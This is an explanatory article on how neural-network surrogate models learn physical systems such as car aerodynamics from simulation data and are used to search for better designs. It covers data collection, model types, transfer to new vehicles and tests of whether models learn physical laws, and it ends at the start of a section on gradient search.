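# How AI learns a physical system from data and proposes better designs, and how the designs go wrong

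## The task: learn the system, then improve it

Data-driven design uses a statistical model to improve a physical object. Engineers collect measurements or simulations of many versions of the object, fit a model that predicts how well any version will perform, and then use the model to search for a better one. The model is now often a neural network, and the objects range from aircraft wings and load-bearing beams to electrical circuits and cars. Simulating or building thousands of designs would take too much time and money, whereas a learned model can predict a design's performance in seconds. Some of these predictions are wrong, though, and a search for the best predicted design also finds designs that the model overrates.

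### A car with a drag coefficient of 0.300

One example serves throughout. A carmaker has a body with a drag coefficient of 0.300 and wants to lower that number without losing cabin volume. Drag is the force with which the air holds back a moving car, and the drag coefficient, C_D, is that force with the effects of speed, size and air density divided out:

force = ½ × air density × speed² × frontal area × C_D

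At 140 km/h, a car with a frontal area of 2.2 square metres and a drag coefficient of 0.300 meets about 600 newtons of drag. Lowering the coefficient to 0.290 reduces the drag by about 20 newtons. Mercedes-Benz estimates that a reduction of 0.01 in the coefficient adds about 2.5% to an electric car's long-distance range, according to *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (Raut, Bor and colleagues, 2026).

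The *design variables*, written x, are the numbers describing the body that the engineers may change, such as the slope of the rear window or the positions of control points on the surface. DrivAerML, a public collection of 500 simulated cars, has 16 of them. The *true performance*, f(x), is how well design x really does, which here is the drag coefficient the finished car would have on the road, so lower is better. Many papers maximise f instead, which is the same problem with the sign of f changed.

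Engineers can't read f(x) off a drawing, so they estimate it with a *reference evaluation*, a slow or expensive simulation or physical test whose result is y. The *learned model*, m(x), often called a surrogate, predicts y quickly and at low cost.

A *constraint* is a condition that every acceptable design must meet. For the car it is V(x) ≥ V₀, where V(x) is the cabin volume of the new body and V₀ is that of the old one. A computer can calculate volume directly from the shape, so this constraint needs no learned model. Some other constraints do need one, such as a minimum lift for a wing, because finding the lift takes a flow simulation.

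The *gradient* of the model, ∇m(x), lists, for each design variable, the rate at which the predicted drag changes when that variable alone changes. If the rate for tail height is −0.0002 per millimetre, raising the tail by 5 millimetres should lower the predicted drag coefficient by about 0.001. These rates apply only close to the current shape, so the computer has to recalculate them after a small move.

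### What a flow simulation computes

The usual reference evaluation in car aerodynamics is computational fluid dynamics, or CFD. An engineer prepares a clean digital surface of the car and fills the space around it with a mesh, a three-dimensional grid of small cells. Each cell holds values for the pressure and velocity of the air inside it. The Navier–Stokes equations, which express the conservation of mass and momentum in a fluid, relate the values in each cell to those in neighbouring cells. A program called a solver starts from a guess and repeatedly corrects the values until the equations balance in every cell. It then adds up the forces from pressure and friction over the car's surface, and the backward component of the total is the drag.

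Much of the computing time comes from the number of cells. *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (Nerrise, Busch and colleagues, 2026) compares five public datasets whose meshes run from 15 million cells to more than 280 million. Turbulence adds to the computing time because the air behind a car breaks up into eddies that never settle. The more detailed methods follow the larger eddies through many short time steps and average the result. A faster method solves directly for a steady flow and replaces all the eddies with an approximate formula. DrivAerML used a detailed method with about 160 million cells per car, while DrivAerNet++, a collection of 8,000 cars, used the faster method with about 24 million.

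Nerrise and colleagues note that a single simulation run can take hours. Mistral (2026), a French AI company that sells learned models of physics, says that engineering simulations in general take hours to weeks of computing per design variant. Preparing the geometry, building the mesh and waiting for a place on the computing cluster add to that time.

### The loop

With these terms the whole procedure fits into five steps.

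1. **Collect data.** Engineers choose designs x₁ to x_N, run a reference evaluation on each and store the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ).
2. **Fit the model.** A training program adjusts m until the average of (m(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over the data is as small as it can make it.
3. **Search.** An *optimiser*, a procedure that changes x to improve the predicted performance, looks for a body with low m(x) that still satisfies V(x) ≥ V₀. The simplest version takes repeated small steps against the gradient, x_new = x − η∇m(x), where η sets the size of the step. *Inverse design* goes the other way: it starts from the wanted drag and works back to a shape.
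4. **Check.** Engineers run reference evaluations on the most promising candidates.
5. **Build.** They make a physical model or prototype and test it.

Suppose the search returns a body with a predicted drag coefficient of 0.287, and CFD then gives 0.293. The body is still an improvement, but only by about half as much as the model predicted. CFD usually gives a higher coefficient than the model does for these bodies, because the search favours bodies whose drag the model underestimates.

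The budget determines what happens after the check. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) separates *offline* design, in which the data are fixed before the search starts, from *online* design, in which the search can include new reference evaluations that are used to refit the model. In an online search, designs with uncertain predictions are worth trying because each result improves the model. An offline search can't correct the model this way, so it does better to avoid such designs. Kim and colleagues also point out that a project can do both, searching online until the money for evaluations runs out and then offline for the final choice.

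Real projects follow the steps less neatly. *Automotive Engineering-Centric Agentic AI Workflow Framework* (2026) describes a car-body workflow in which a software agent proposes changes to the shape and checks the predicted drag, the constraints and earlier cases. The agent then ranks its next moves: accept the design, refine a few variables, search further nearby, or send the body to CFD for confirmation.

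### Learning from the car or from a simulation of it

The results y in step 1 can come from physical tests or from a simulator. A wind tunnel measures a real flow, with some instrument error, but someone has to build each shape tested. A simulator can produce thousands of results far more easily, but they describe the simulated system rather than the real one. *EngiBench* (Felten, Apaza and colleagues, 2025), a library of engineering design problems, states in its definition of the task that the function available to the search only approximates the true objective, because of numerical approximations and other assumptions in the simulation.

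Let s(x) be the drag that the simulator gives for body x. The error of a model that learned from the simulator then splits into two parts:

m(x) − f(x) = [m(x) − s(x)] + [s(x) − f(x)]

More simulations and better training shrink the first bracket but not the second, which is the simulator's own error. Even a model that reproduced the simulator perfectly would inherit all of that error. The harm depends on whether the error varies with the shape. If the CFD value for every body is 0.004 too low, the ranking of the bodies is still right. But if the error is larger for steep rear windows than for shallow ones, the optimiser may steepen or flatten the window for no real gain, and a check with the same simulator will show the same false improvement.

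Adding physical measurements to a neural network's training data can reduce the error it inherits from the simulator. In *AI Models Trained on Physics Are Changing Engineering* (Genkina, IEEE Spectrum, 2026), Jacomo Corbo, who heads the physics-AI company PhysicsX, argues that it is often hard to find out why a simulation and an experiment disagree. Training the network on a few experimental results is easier and requires no diagnosis, and Corbo thinks the network could then become more accurate than the simulator that supplied most of its data. The idea is sound for designs that resemble the tested ones, but the article gives no measurements of how well the correction works for other designs.

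The first bracket has its own weakness, the *training range*, which is the kinds of design and condition that the data represent. Designs beyond it are *out of distribution*. Nerrise and colleagues trained five kinds of neural network on DrivAerML and then tested them on other datasets without further training. One had an error of 0.042 when predicting surface pressure on DrivAerML cars and 1.020 on DrivAerNet++ cars. A network of the same kind trained on only ten DrivAerNet++ simulations had an error of 0.215 on DrivAerNet++ cars. Unfamiliar shapes explain only part of the increase in error, since the two datasets also differ in air speed and in how they treat turbulence.

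A familiar type of vehicle can still fall outside the training range if it combines features in a new way. Raut and colleagues, who work at the simulation company Luminary, split 484 DrivAerML cars so that 41 combined three features of rear window, underbody and ride height. The other 443 included cars with each feature and each pair of features, but none with all three, and the researchers treated the combination as a new task for the model. An optimiser that changes many variables at once will easily produce such combinations, even if it keeps each variable within familiar limits.

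The errors can exceed the improvements that engineers want. In another experiment, Raut and colleagues trained a network on 1,981 sport utility vehicles and then on 200 pickup trucks. Its predicted drag coefficients for new trucks were off by about 0.015 on average, one and a half times the reduction that Mercedes-Benz says adds 2.5% to range. Some of that error may be the same for all the trucks and cancel when engineers compare two of them, but they cannot tell how much from the average alone.

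### From response surfaces to neural networks

The loop was in use before neural networks became part of it. In 1951 George Box and K. B. Wilson, at the British chemical company ICI, published a method for finding the conditions under which a chemical process works best. They ran a small, planned set of trials, fitted a simple formula to the results, moved the conditions in the direction of improvement and ran new trials there. The fitted formula, later called a response surface, was typically a quadratic polynomial. In d variables, such a polynomial has (d+1)(d+2)/2 coefficients, which is 6 for two variables and 153 for the 16 variables of DrivAerML. Fitting it requires at least that many trials. It can describe only one hill, valley or saddle, so it suits a small region of the design space better than a wide one.

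By the late 1980s, the trial was often a computer simulation. Jerome Sacks, William Welch, Toby Mitchell and Henry Wynn published a statistical treatment of these computer experiments in 1989, and engineers adopted its central model, the Gaussian process, during the 1990s. A Gaussian process predicts the result for a new design from the results for similar designs, with an error bar that widens where data are sparse. In 1998, Donald Jones, Matthias Schonlau and Welch used that error bar to decide which design to simulate next. Large datasets are a problem for the method because the computation grows with the cube of the number of data points, as Kim and colleagues note, so ten times the data requires a thousand times the computation.

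Neural networks can handle far more data, although Kim and colleagues add that their uncertainty estimates can be less reliable. They can also predict more than the single number that Box and Wilson's polynomial returned. A current network for car aerodynamics can take in the whole surface of the body and return the pressure and friction at every point, from which a short calculation gives the drag. For a long time, there was no public data for training such networks. Faez Ahmed of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the creators of DrivAerNet++, told MIT News in 2024 that evaluating designs was so expensive that manufacturers could often change a car only slightly from one version to the next.

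### Carmakers in 2026

General Motors now uses a learned model in its design studios. Its designers used to release a surface to the aerodynamics engineers, who ran CFD and reported back days or weeks later, often after the surface had changed. GM's own researchers built the model, which GM (2026) calls a "virtual wind tunnel", and trained it on CFD data generated for the purpose. It sends its drag predictions straight to the designers' sculpting software. Rene Strauss, the company's director of virtual integration engineering, says the old cycle took about two weeks and a decision about a roofline could now take one minute and 18 seconds.

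That would be a speed-up of about 15,000 times, but it compares a computation with a whole office process, including handovers between departments. Corbo's figure for physics models in general, between 10,000 and almost a million times faster than simulation, covers only computing time. It is also a vendor's claim, and it leaves out the time spent running the simulations that produced the training data.

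Fast Company Middle East's *AI is eliminating one of the biggest bottlenecks of car design* reports that a promising GM design still gets a full CFD analysis, then perhaps a scale model in clay, and finally the physical wind tunnel. According to Genkina, GM keeps separate AI models for different types of car, such as SUVs and sedans, and takes the drag figure for the official fuel economy rating from the wind tunnel. Strauss told Genkina that accuracy is therefore not a huge concern at the design stage. This is reasonable when the model rates a body too highly, because later tests will expose the error, but a good body that the model rates too low never reaches those tests.

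Jaguar Land Rover went from about 50 design evaluations a day to about 1,500, according to *From 50 to 1,500 evaluations a day*, a customer story by Neural Concept, which supplies the software. The models behind the faster rate learned from more than 20,000 simulations, which would take at least 400 days to run at 50 a day. Neural Concept says the results are in line with CFD and wind-tunnel tests but publishes no error figures with the claim. *Q&A* (Blanco, 2026), an interview for the engineering society SAE, names Subaru and GM as other users of the software.

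The suppliers disagree about how far AI will replace simulation. Thomas von Tschammer of Neural Concept told Genkina that AI will never fully replace it and belongs mainly in the early stages, where engineers want to compare many options. Corbo wants to remove simulation from the workflow altogether. Someone would still have to produce the training data, and a body unlike any earlier one would need new data.

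Carmakers are beginning to use AI for crash safety, as they have for aerodynamics. In June GM (2026) claimed to have cut the time for a roof-crush analysis from 8 to 40 hours down to less than 5 minutes. In December Mistral presented a model of frontal impacts trained on 40,000 simulations of eight vehicles, which customers are only beginning to try on their own crash data. Physical crash tests remain the final reference, but each one destroys a prototype, so carmakers reserve them for a few designs.

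## Collecting data and training the model

Many companies already have years of data when a design project begins, such as sensor logs from a plant or wind-tunnel results for every car they have built. These records show how a system behaved while people were running it, so they also contain patterns caused by those people's decisions. A model can learn these patterns as if they were part of the system's physics.

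### Why records can mislead

If a plant's operators open a cooling valve when the plant runs hot, the logs will show high temperatures when the valve is wide open. A model fitted only to valve position and temperature will then predict that opening the valve heats the plant. Its predictions will be good as long as the operators keep using the valve the same way, but an optimiser that uses the model to lower the temperature would close the valve and make the plant hotter.

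Suppose the temperature T, in °C, depends on the heat load L, in megawatts, and on the valve opening V, in percent:

T = 40 + 2L − 0.5V

Each extra percent of valve opening cools the plant by half a degree. But if the operators always set V = 2L, every entry in the log also satisfies T = 40 + 0.5V, so a straight line fitted to temperature against valve opening rises by half a degree per percent. Recording the load L does not help, because load and valve opening always move together, and T = 40 + L fits the log as well as the true formula. Ten more years of the same operation would not show which formula is right.

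Statisticians distinguish *observation* from *intervention*. The observed average is the mean temperature during the hours when the valve happened to stand at 40%, while the intervention average is what the mean would be if someone set the valve to 40% whatever the load. If the plant spends half its time at 10 megawatts and half at 20, the observed average is 60 °C and the intervention average is 50 °C. An optimiser needs the intervention average because it changes the valve setting.

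Engineers get the data they need by changing the input on purpose. In *system identification*, a branch of control engineering, they plan the inputs in advance and build models of machines from the measured inputs and outputs. In the plant, the engineers would add a small change d to the operators' setting, so that V = 2L + d, and toss a coin to decide whether d is +5 or −5. The coin has nothing to do with the load, so over many tosses the average load is the same in both groups. The +5 hours are 5 °C cooler than the −5 hours, which gives the true effect of −0.5 °C per percent, even if nobody recorded the load. A real plant also takes time to respond, so engineers hold some settings briefly and others for long periods. Safety and lost production limit how much they can change the settings.

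In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested learned models of three simulated machines: a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a jointed arm. They drove each machine with random inputs for 1,000 runs of 100 steps so that the data would cover a wide range of states. A skilled controller would have kept the pole upright, leaving almost no data on how it falls.

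A carmaker's archive has the same weakness as the plant's log. If the older cars with steep rear windows also tended to sit low on the road, the archive alone cannot show which feature lowered the drag.

### Choosing which designs to simulate

In a simulator, engineers can set every design variable as they like, but they must choose which designs to run because there are too many combinations to simulate them all. With 16 variables, as in DrivAerML, trying only a low and a high value of each takes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 simulations, and trying three values of each takes about 43 million.

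Space-filling samples spread a fixed number of designs over the whole range of every variable. A common method is the *Latin hypercube*. For 500 cars, it divides the range of each variable into 500 equal slices and chooses the cars so that every slice contains exactly one. If tail height runs from 0 to 50 millimetres, the sample has a car in every 0.1-millimetre slice, whereas a grid with three values per variable has only three tail heights. *Sobol sequences* give a similar spread and let engineers add more designs later without starting again. Both methods include many bad designs, which are useful because a model trained only on good ones has no data on where the drag gets worse.

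These samples cover each variable well on its own but miss most combinations of variables. The range has 65,536 corners, one for each combination of low and high values, and with only 500 cars, more than 99% of those corners have no car in their part of the range. This often does little harm, because many effects depend on only one or two variables. But the combination of rear window, underbody and ride height that Raut and colleagues held out was one of these gaps.

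### What the data cost

In *Compute-optimal data scaling for neural surrogates via multi-fidelity training*, Setinek, Paischer and colleagues (2026) simulated the steady flow around airfoils, which are two-dimensional cross-sections of wings. Running all their samples at the finest setting took about 13,580 core-hours. A core-hour is one processor core working for one hour, so a 64-core computer would need almost nine days. A single detailed simulation of a whole car is far larger than any of these airfoil simulations.

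Researchers can reduce the computation each simulation needs by using a coarser mesh or by stopping the solver before the equations fully balance. Both reduce accuracy at known rates. With N mesh points, the mesh error shrinks in proportion to N^−α, where α depends on the numerical method. After K rounds of correction, the solver's error shrinks in proportion to ρ^K, where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The same amount of computing time can therefore produce a few accurate simulations, many rough ones or a mixture.

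Setinek and colleagues set the mixture with a single number λ. They put the quality q of each setting on a common scale, with higher values for finer simulations, and draw setting i with probability

pᵢ = exp(λqᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λqⱼ)

For example, a simulator might have three settings, with quality q of 0, 0.5 and 1, that require 1, 4 and 16 units of computation per run. With λ = −2, about 67% of the simulations are coarse, 24% are medium and 9% are fine. The average run then requires about 3 units, so the same amount of computation produces about five times as many simulations as running only fine ones. The network receives q as an extra input so that it can learn how coarse results differ from fine ones. Engineers set q to 1 when they use the network.

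To reach an average error of 2% in the predicted airflow, mixing fine simulations with coarser ones reduced the computing time needed to produce the data by a factor of 2.4 for one network and 2.5 for another. On the 64-core computer, the time fell from about two days to 19 hours. Over 20 combinations of problem, network and type of error, the average reduction was a factor of 3.1 and the largest 6.3. The benefit was greatest when there was enough computing time for 100 to 500 fine simulations, and the researchers point out that DrivAerML is about that size. With very large amounts of computing time, fine data alone does as well.

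The researchers did not test the method on three-dimensional cars or on flows that change with time. They also left out errors in the physical model, such as those from an approximate turbulence formula, because they found little evidence that data transfer well across such differences. The study therefore does not show whether a carmaker could successfully mix detailed simulations with ones that use a turbulence formula that needs less computation.

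### Gaussian processes for small datasets

The choice of model depends mostly on how much data there is and what the model has to predict. For a few hundred results and a single number such as drag, a Gaussian process is often the natural choice. It starts from a formula for how similar two designs are, for example

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²)

where s is the typical spread of the results and ℓ is the distance over which designs stay similar. Let K be the table of similarities between all pairs of simulated designs, k(x) the list of similarities between a new design x and each simulated one, y the results measured from their expected average, and σ² the variance of the noise. The prediction and its uncertainty, known as the posterior mean and variance, are

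mean: m(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance: v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

where I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the known results. The variance starts at its full value, s², and falls as simulated designs come closer to x.

With one simulation and no noise, the formulas are easy to work out by hand. Suppose engineers expect a drag coefficient of 0.300, with a standard deviation of 0.010, and ℓ is 20 millimetres of tail height. They simulate one car and get 0.290. For a tail 10 millimetres higher, the similarity is 88% of its maximum, so the model predicts 0.291 with a standard deviation of 0.005. For a tail 60 millimetres higher, the similarity is about 1% of its maximum, so the model again predicts 0.300 with a standard deviation of 0.010.

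The error bar is reliable only if the similarity formula matches how the system behaves. For example, if the air suddenly separates from the rear window at a certain angle, the drag jumps, and a formula that assumes smooth change can give a narrow error bar around a wrong prediction. Gaussian processes are also slow on large datasets and must be extended to predict pressure at every point of a surface.

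### Graph networks and neural operators

Neural networks handle whole fields more easily. A *graph-network simulator* represents the system as points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). In a crash model, the nodes could be points on the sheet metal, each joined to its neighbours. At every time step, a small neural network computes a message for each edge from the relative position and motion of the two nodes it joins. The program adds up the messages arriving at each node, a second network turns the sum into an acceleration or a displacement, and the program moves the node. The program uses the same two networks throughout the mesh, so engineers can apply them to a mesh with a different number of nodes.

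Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, use a compact form of this calculation to predict orbits. For body i and every other body j, let r be the vector from i to j, and let w be the last displacement of j minus the last displacement of i. A network takes |r|², |w|² and r·w and returns two weights, α and β. The predicted displacement of body i is then

dᵢ = Σⱼ (αr + βw)

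Suppose a star is at rest at (0, 0) and a planet at (2, 0) moved by (0, 0.5) in the last step. For the planet, r = (−2, 0) and w = (0, −0.5), so the inputs to the network are 4, 0.25 and 0. If the network returns α = 0.06 and β = −1, the planet's next displacement is 0.06 × (−2, 0) − (0, −0.5) = (−0.12, 0.5). The planet keeps its sideways motion, falls 0.12 towards the star and arrives at (1.88, 0.5), where the next step begins. To match Newton's law of gravity at every distance, α would have to be inversely proportional to the cube of the distance.

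The network's inputs do not change when the whole system rotates, so it does not have to learn that gravity is the same in every direction. Christou and colleagues compared this design with a network of almost equal size that lacked the symmetry. In both cases, the output only guided a larger network that made the final forecast. Averaged over 12 rotations and five training runs, the mean squared error was 0.113 square astronomical units with the symmetric network and 0.241 with the other (one astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). The symmetric version had the lower error in four of the five runs.

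A simulator that works step by step uses each prediction as input for the next, so small errors grow. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gave a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, the first 50 positions of a planet and let it generate the next 50. The predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the forecasts much more stable, because the network learned from slightly wrong inputs like those it would later produce itself.

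Graph networks suit irregular meshes and systems that change over time, such as car crashes. But information crosses only one edge in each round of message passing, so on a large mesh it needs many rounds or added shortcuts to get from one end of a car to the other.

*Neural operators* take in a whole field, such as the heat supplied at every point of a plate, and return another, such as the temperature. The Fourier neural operator is a well-known example. One of its layers updates the field u at each position z by

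u_new(z) = g( W u(z) + F⁻¹[R · F[u]](z) )

F splits the field into waves of different lengths, R holds learned weights for the longest waves, and F⁻¹ turns the result back into a field. W is a learned weight that acts at each position separately, and g is a simple nonlinear function. Because the waves span the whole field, every layer connects distant points at once. The method suits smooth fields on regular grids, and in principle the same weights work on finer or coarser grids.

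It is not always the best choice even there. Setinek and colleagues compared it with a U-Net, a network from image processing that combines coarse and fine views of a picture. On a standard equation for steady fields in one and two dimensions, the U-Net's error was two to three times lower with the largest datasets.

Nerrise and colleagues report errors in predicting surface pressure on cars for five networks trained on the same DrivAerML simulations. Two transformers, GeoTransolver and Transolver, had errors of 0.037 and 0.042. Two neural operators for irregular shapes, DoMINO and GINO, had errors of 0.186 and 0.268, and the graph network X-MeshGraphNet had an error of 0.278. The networks also differ in size and training recipe, so these results don't isolate the effect of network type.

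### Finding the equation itself

All these models are hard to interpret. In equation discovery, engineers look for a short formula instead. One method is *sparse regression*, in which they list the terms that might appear in the formula and fit the coefficients with a penalty that drives most of them to zero.

Drag itself gives an example. A car coasts in neutral on a flat road while an instrument records its speed v. The engineers propose

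dv/dt = c₀ + c₁v + c₂v² + c₃v³

and choose the coefficients that minimise the squared error plus λ Σ|cᵢ|, where a larger λ leaves fewer terms. For a 1,500-kilogram car with a drag coefficient of 0.300, the answer should be close to dv/dt = −0.098 − 0.000264v². The constant is rolling resistance. Multiplying the other coefficient by the mass and dividing by half the air density and the frontal area gives back the 0.300. The method fails if the right term is missing from the list, and noise in the speed becomes worse when the computer calculates its rate of change.

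*Symbolic regression* builds candidate formulas from variables and operations such as addition and division, and searches for one that is accurate and short. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, applied it to a quantity they had read out of a neural network trained to predict the flow of a hot, turbulent gas. The search returned E ≈ 1.48P, where E is the internal energy and P is the pressure. The correct factor is 1.5. For a network that had failed to learn the flow of a supernova explosion, the same search returned a formula with no physical meaning. Because this type of search always returns a formula, the result needs testing on new data.

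A correct equation can hold well beyond the training range, which makes equation discovery attractive for systems with few variables and a simple law. It is less suited to predicting a body's drag from 16 shape variables, because that relationship probably has no short formula.

### Known equations with learned coefficients

Engineers often know most of the equations already. Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, keep the equations of motion and learn only the coefficients that depend on the design. They write the next state of the machine as

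next state = f̃(state, control, κ(x, s))

where f̃ is the known mechanics, x the design and s the local operating condition. For the wing of a glider, their test case, κ contains the coefficients of lift, drag and turning moment. The operating condition s contains the angle of the wing to the air and the Reynolds number, which combines speed, size and viscosity. For the car, Newton's second law gives the acceleration at any speed, and only C_D(x) needs learning.

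The network then has much less to learn. Its inputs are the design and one or two numbers describing the flow, and it cannot get the mass or the speed wrong because the known equations handle them. This approach assumes that the coefficients depend only on present conditions, which is not true during a gust or a rapid turn because the air takes time to adjust.

Christou and colleagues used a pendulum to compare models with and without known physical structure. A network that predicted future image features and translated them into angles had an average error of 0.88 radians over 400 steps. The error fell to 0.22 radians when a learned formula for the pendulum's energy gave the acceleration and a standard numerical method used it to advance the motion. The researchers then replaced the energy formula with an unrestricted network that learned the acceleration from the same data, and kept the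 same numerical method. This version had an error of 0.25 radians, against 0.21 for the energy version over the same five training runs. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from learning accelerations and integrating them. The energy formula made a larger difference to energy conservation, with the pendulum's energy drifting about 40 times less.

### Moving to another kind of vehicle

The five DrivAerML networks failed on new types of vehicle, which a model that had learned the physics of air should be able to handle. Nerrise and colleagues tested them on DrivAerNet++ and three other collections, one of sport utility vehicles and two of simplified car-like bodies. Without further training, the networks' errors ranged from 0.58 to 2.04. A model that predicted zero pressure everywhere would have an error of 1, and they did worse than that in nine of the 20 pairings of network and collection.

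The usual remedy is *fine-tuning*, continuing the training on a few simulations of the new vehicle. With ten such simulations, fine-tuned networks beat identical ones trained from scratch on the same ten in only 17 of 40 comparisons. GeoTransolver's pressure error on one of the simplified bodies was 41% higher with fine-tuning than with training from scratch. Fine-tuned DoMINO predicted the pressure and friction on the sport utility vehicles better than the version trained from scratch, but its drag error was nearly three times as large, so a carmaker comparing only the surface predictions would have chosen the wrong network for lowering drag.

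Similar shapes did not guarantee success. The sport utility vehicles lie closer to the DrivAerML cars than the simplified bodies do, yet fine-tuning won in only 5 of 15 comparisons on them, about as seldom as on the simplified bodies. Nerrise and colleagues explain this with an upper limit on how much the error can change between the old data and the new:

change in error ≤ L × (distance between the shapes) + δ

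L describes how quickly the error changes with shape. The term δ covers everything else that differs between the datasets, including the solver, the turbulence formula and the air speed. Choosing more similar cars does not reduce δ.

Fine-tuning also made the networks less accurate on cars they had already learned. After Transolver was fine-tuned on DrivAerNet++, its error on DrivAerML rose from 0.042 to 0.350. Mixing old simulations into the new training data reduced the error to 0.072, with almost no loss of accuracy on the new cars. Nerrise and colleagues' method selects old cars that resemble the new ones and ignores updates that conflict with the new data. In this case its error was 0.096, higher than with simple mixing.

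### Pre-training on simple physics

Training the network first on data that is easy to obtain can also reduce the number of simulations needed. Three-dimensional shapes are plentiful, but Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *GeoPT* that training on shapes alone can make a network worse at physics afterwards, because a motionless shape contains no information about flow or force. They therefore add artificial motion. *With a feel for physics, AI models simulate a wider range* (Shipps, 2026), published by MIT, describes tiny particles that move towards an object at various speeds and angles and stick where they hit it. The network learned from 1.3 million such samples, all produced without a flow solver.

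The particles have no pressure or viscosity, so they don't simulate real airflow. The network plausibly learns from them which parts of a body face the flow and which are sheltered, and it can then learn the rest from real simulations. In tests with cars, aircraft, ships and crashes, Wu and colleagues needed 20% to 60% fewer real simulations, and training was about twice as fast. The largest saving was for a ship's hull in air and waves. With the same savings, a collection like DrivAerML would need 200 to 400 simulations instead of 500.

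That is a worthwhile saving for a carmaker that plans to run its own simulations anyway. The result doesn't show how well such a network would do in Nerrise and colleagues' test, where the solver and the turbulence formula change along with the shape.

### Does good prediction mean that the model learned the law?

Planetary orbits are a good test of whether a model has learned a physical law, because the law is known and simple. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that falls with the square of the distance, a law that also explained tides and falling objects. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems and tested whether it had learned Newton's law.

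The model's predictions of the next position were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of the variation that a model accounts for). The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, but its predictions were poor. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They applied symbolic regression to its predictions for five separate samples and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which depends on only one of the two masses and not on distance. The same method produced Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

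The five formulas should be interpreted with some caution, because symbolic regression will also fit a formula to errors. They show that the force predictions followed no consistent law, but the transformer may not contain five separate laws. The poor force predictions are stronger evidence than the formulas.

Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure to how positions were encoded for the transformer. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own code, with random starting values. The codes for neighbouring positions were therefore unrelated at first, and even after training they only roughly reflected the order of the positions. A network can hardly compute a force that depends on distance if it represents positions this inaccurately.

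They replaced the codes with ordinary numbers, added noise during training and varied how many past positions the transformer could use. With 100 positions, a simple linear formula could recover the size and shape of the ellipse from the network's internal values with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With two positions, the result was reversed, and the R² for the force was about 0.999. Newton's law requires two positions because the present and previous positions give the velocity, and the force gives the change in velocity. The network with 100 positions had learned Kepler's description, while the one with two had learned something close to Newton's. The 100-position network's long-range forecasts were also better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

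*Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* concludes that different internal models can fit the same data equally well, and that more varied tasks would distinguish them. If a star's mass doubled halfway through an orbit, a model based on force could recalculate the orbit from that moment, but a model that continues an ellipse could not. Liu and colleagues did not test such a change, and gave every star the same gravitational pull.

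Internò and colleagues object to this test because fine-tuning changes the network's weights and can destroy the knowledge the test is meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, fitting only a linear formula to predict the force from the network's internal values. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data contained stars of only one mass, and the network lost much of its information about speed and distance during fine-tuning.

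This shows that the trained network held more information about force than Vafa's test revealed, but not that it had learned the law. The force read out of the network was still off by about 25% on average, and a network can contain information that it doesn't use in its predictions. Vafa's team asked the more practical question of whether the network would use the law in a new task after a few examples, and with the usual method of fine-tuning it still does not.

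Building more physics into the model helps. Vafa and colleagues note that Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity in 2023 from a graph network with the laws of motion already built in. Christou and colleagues made a smaller change, training the transformer to also predict each planet's angular momentum, a measure of rotation that stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, the mean squared error of its forecasts fell from 0.86 to 0.14. Some of this improvement probably came from extra information, because calculating angular momentum requires masses and velocities, which the plain version never received. When both versions received those numbers as inputs, the error was 0.23 for the plain version and 0.14 for the version trained on angular momentum, which had the lower error in only three of the five runs.

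An agent's success at a task is even weaker evidence that its model is accurate. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider studied three kinds of AI agent that learn a model of their surroundings and use it to choose actions. They compared the internal state each model predicted with the one it computed from what actually happened. Some agents balanced a pole or swung up a pendulum even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. In one type of agent, the researchers removed the parts that had learned directly which actions lead to reward, and planned with the learned model alone. The versions that used camera images then scored far lower on both tasks.

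## Searching the model for a better design

A search of the trained model can only return designs that the design variables can describe, so engineers have to choose the description first.

### Describing a design with numbers

EngiBench, the library of engineering problems from Felten and colleagues, represents an airfoil as 192 points on its outline, plus the angle at which it meets the air. It represents a beam as an image of 50 by 100 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1 for the amount of material there. A three-dimensional heat conductor is represented as a block of voxels, the solid equivalent of pixels. A search can open a hole or grow a new strut anywhere in a design made of pixels or voxels, but it can't make a hole by moving the points of a single outline.

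For a car body, the variables are usually control points or a few named dimensions. Moving a control point smoothly moves the surface near it. No combination of the 16 variables in DrivAerML puts an air duct through the front bumper, so a search over them will miss the duct even if it would lower the drag more than any other change.

Adding variables never makes the best possible design worse. If X is the set of designs that one description allows, and X′ is a larger set that contains all of X, then

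min f(x) over X′ ≤ min f(x) over X

But the better design may be harder to find, and many of the added designs may be useless. A list of 192 free points can describe any smooth airfoil, but also many jagged ones. Felten and colleagues trained neural networks to draw airfoils and then tried to simulate the results. When a network placed the points freely, about 30% of the simulations failed, mostly because breaks in the outline stopped the program from building a mesh. The failure rate was 1.4% for a similar network that drew the outline with Bézier curves, which are smooth by construction.

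### Gradient search

Once the variables are fixed, gradient search repeats four steps:

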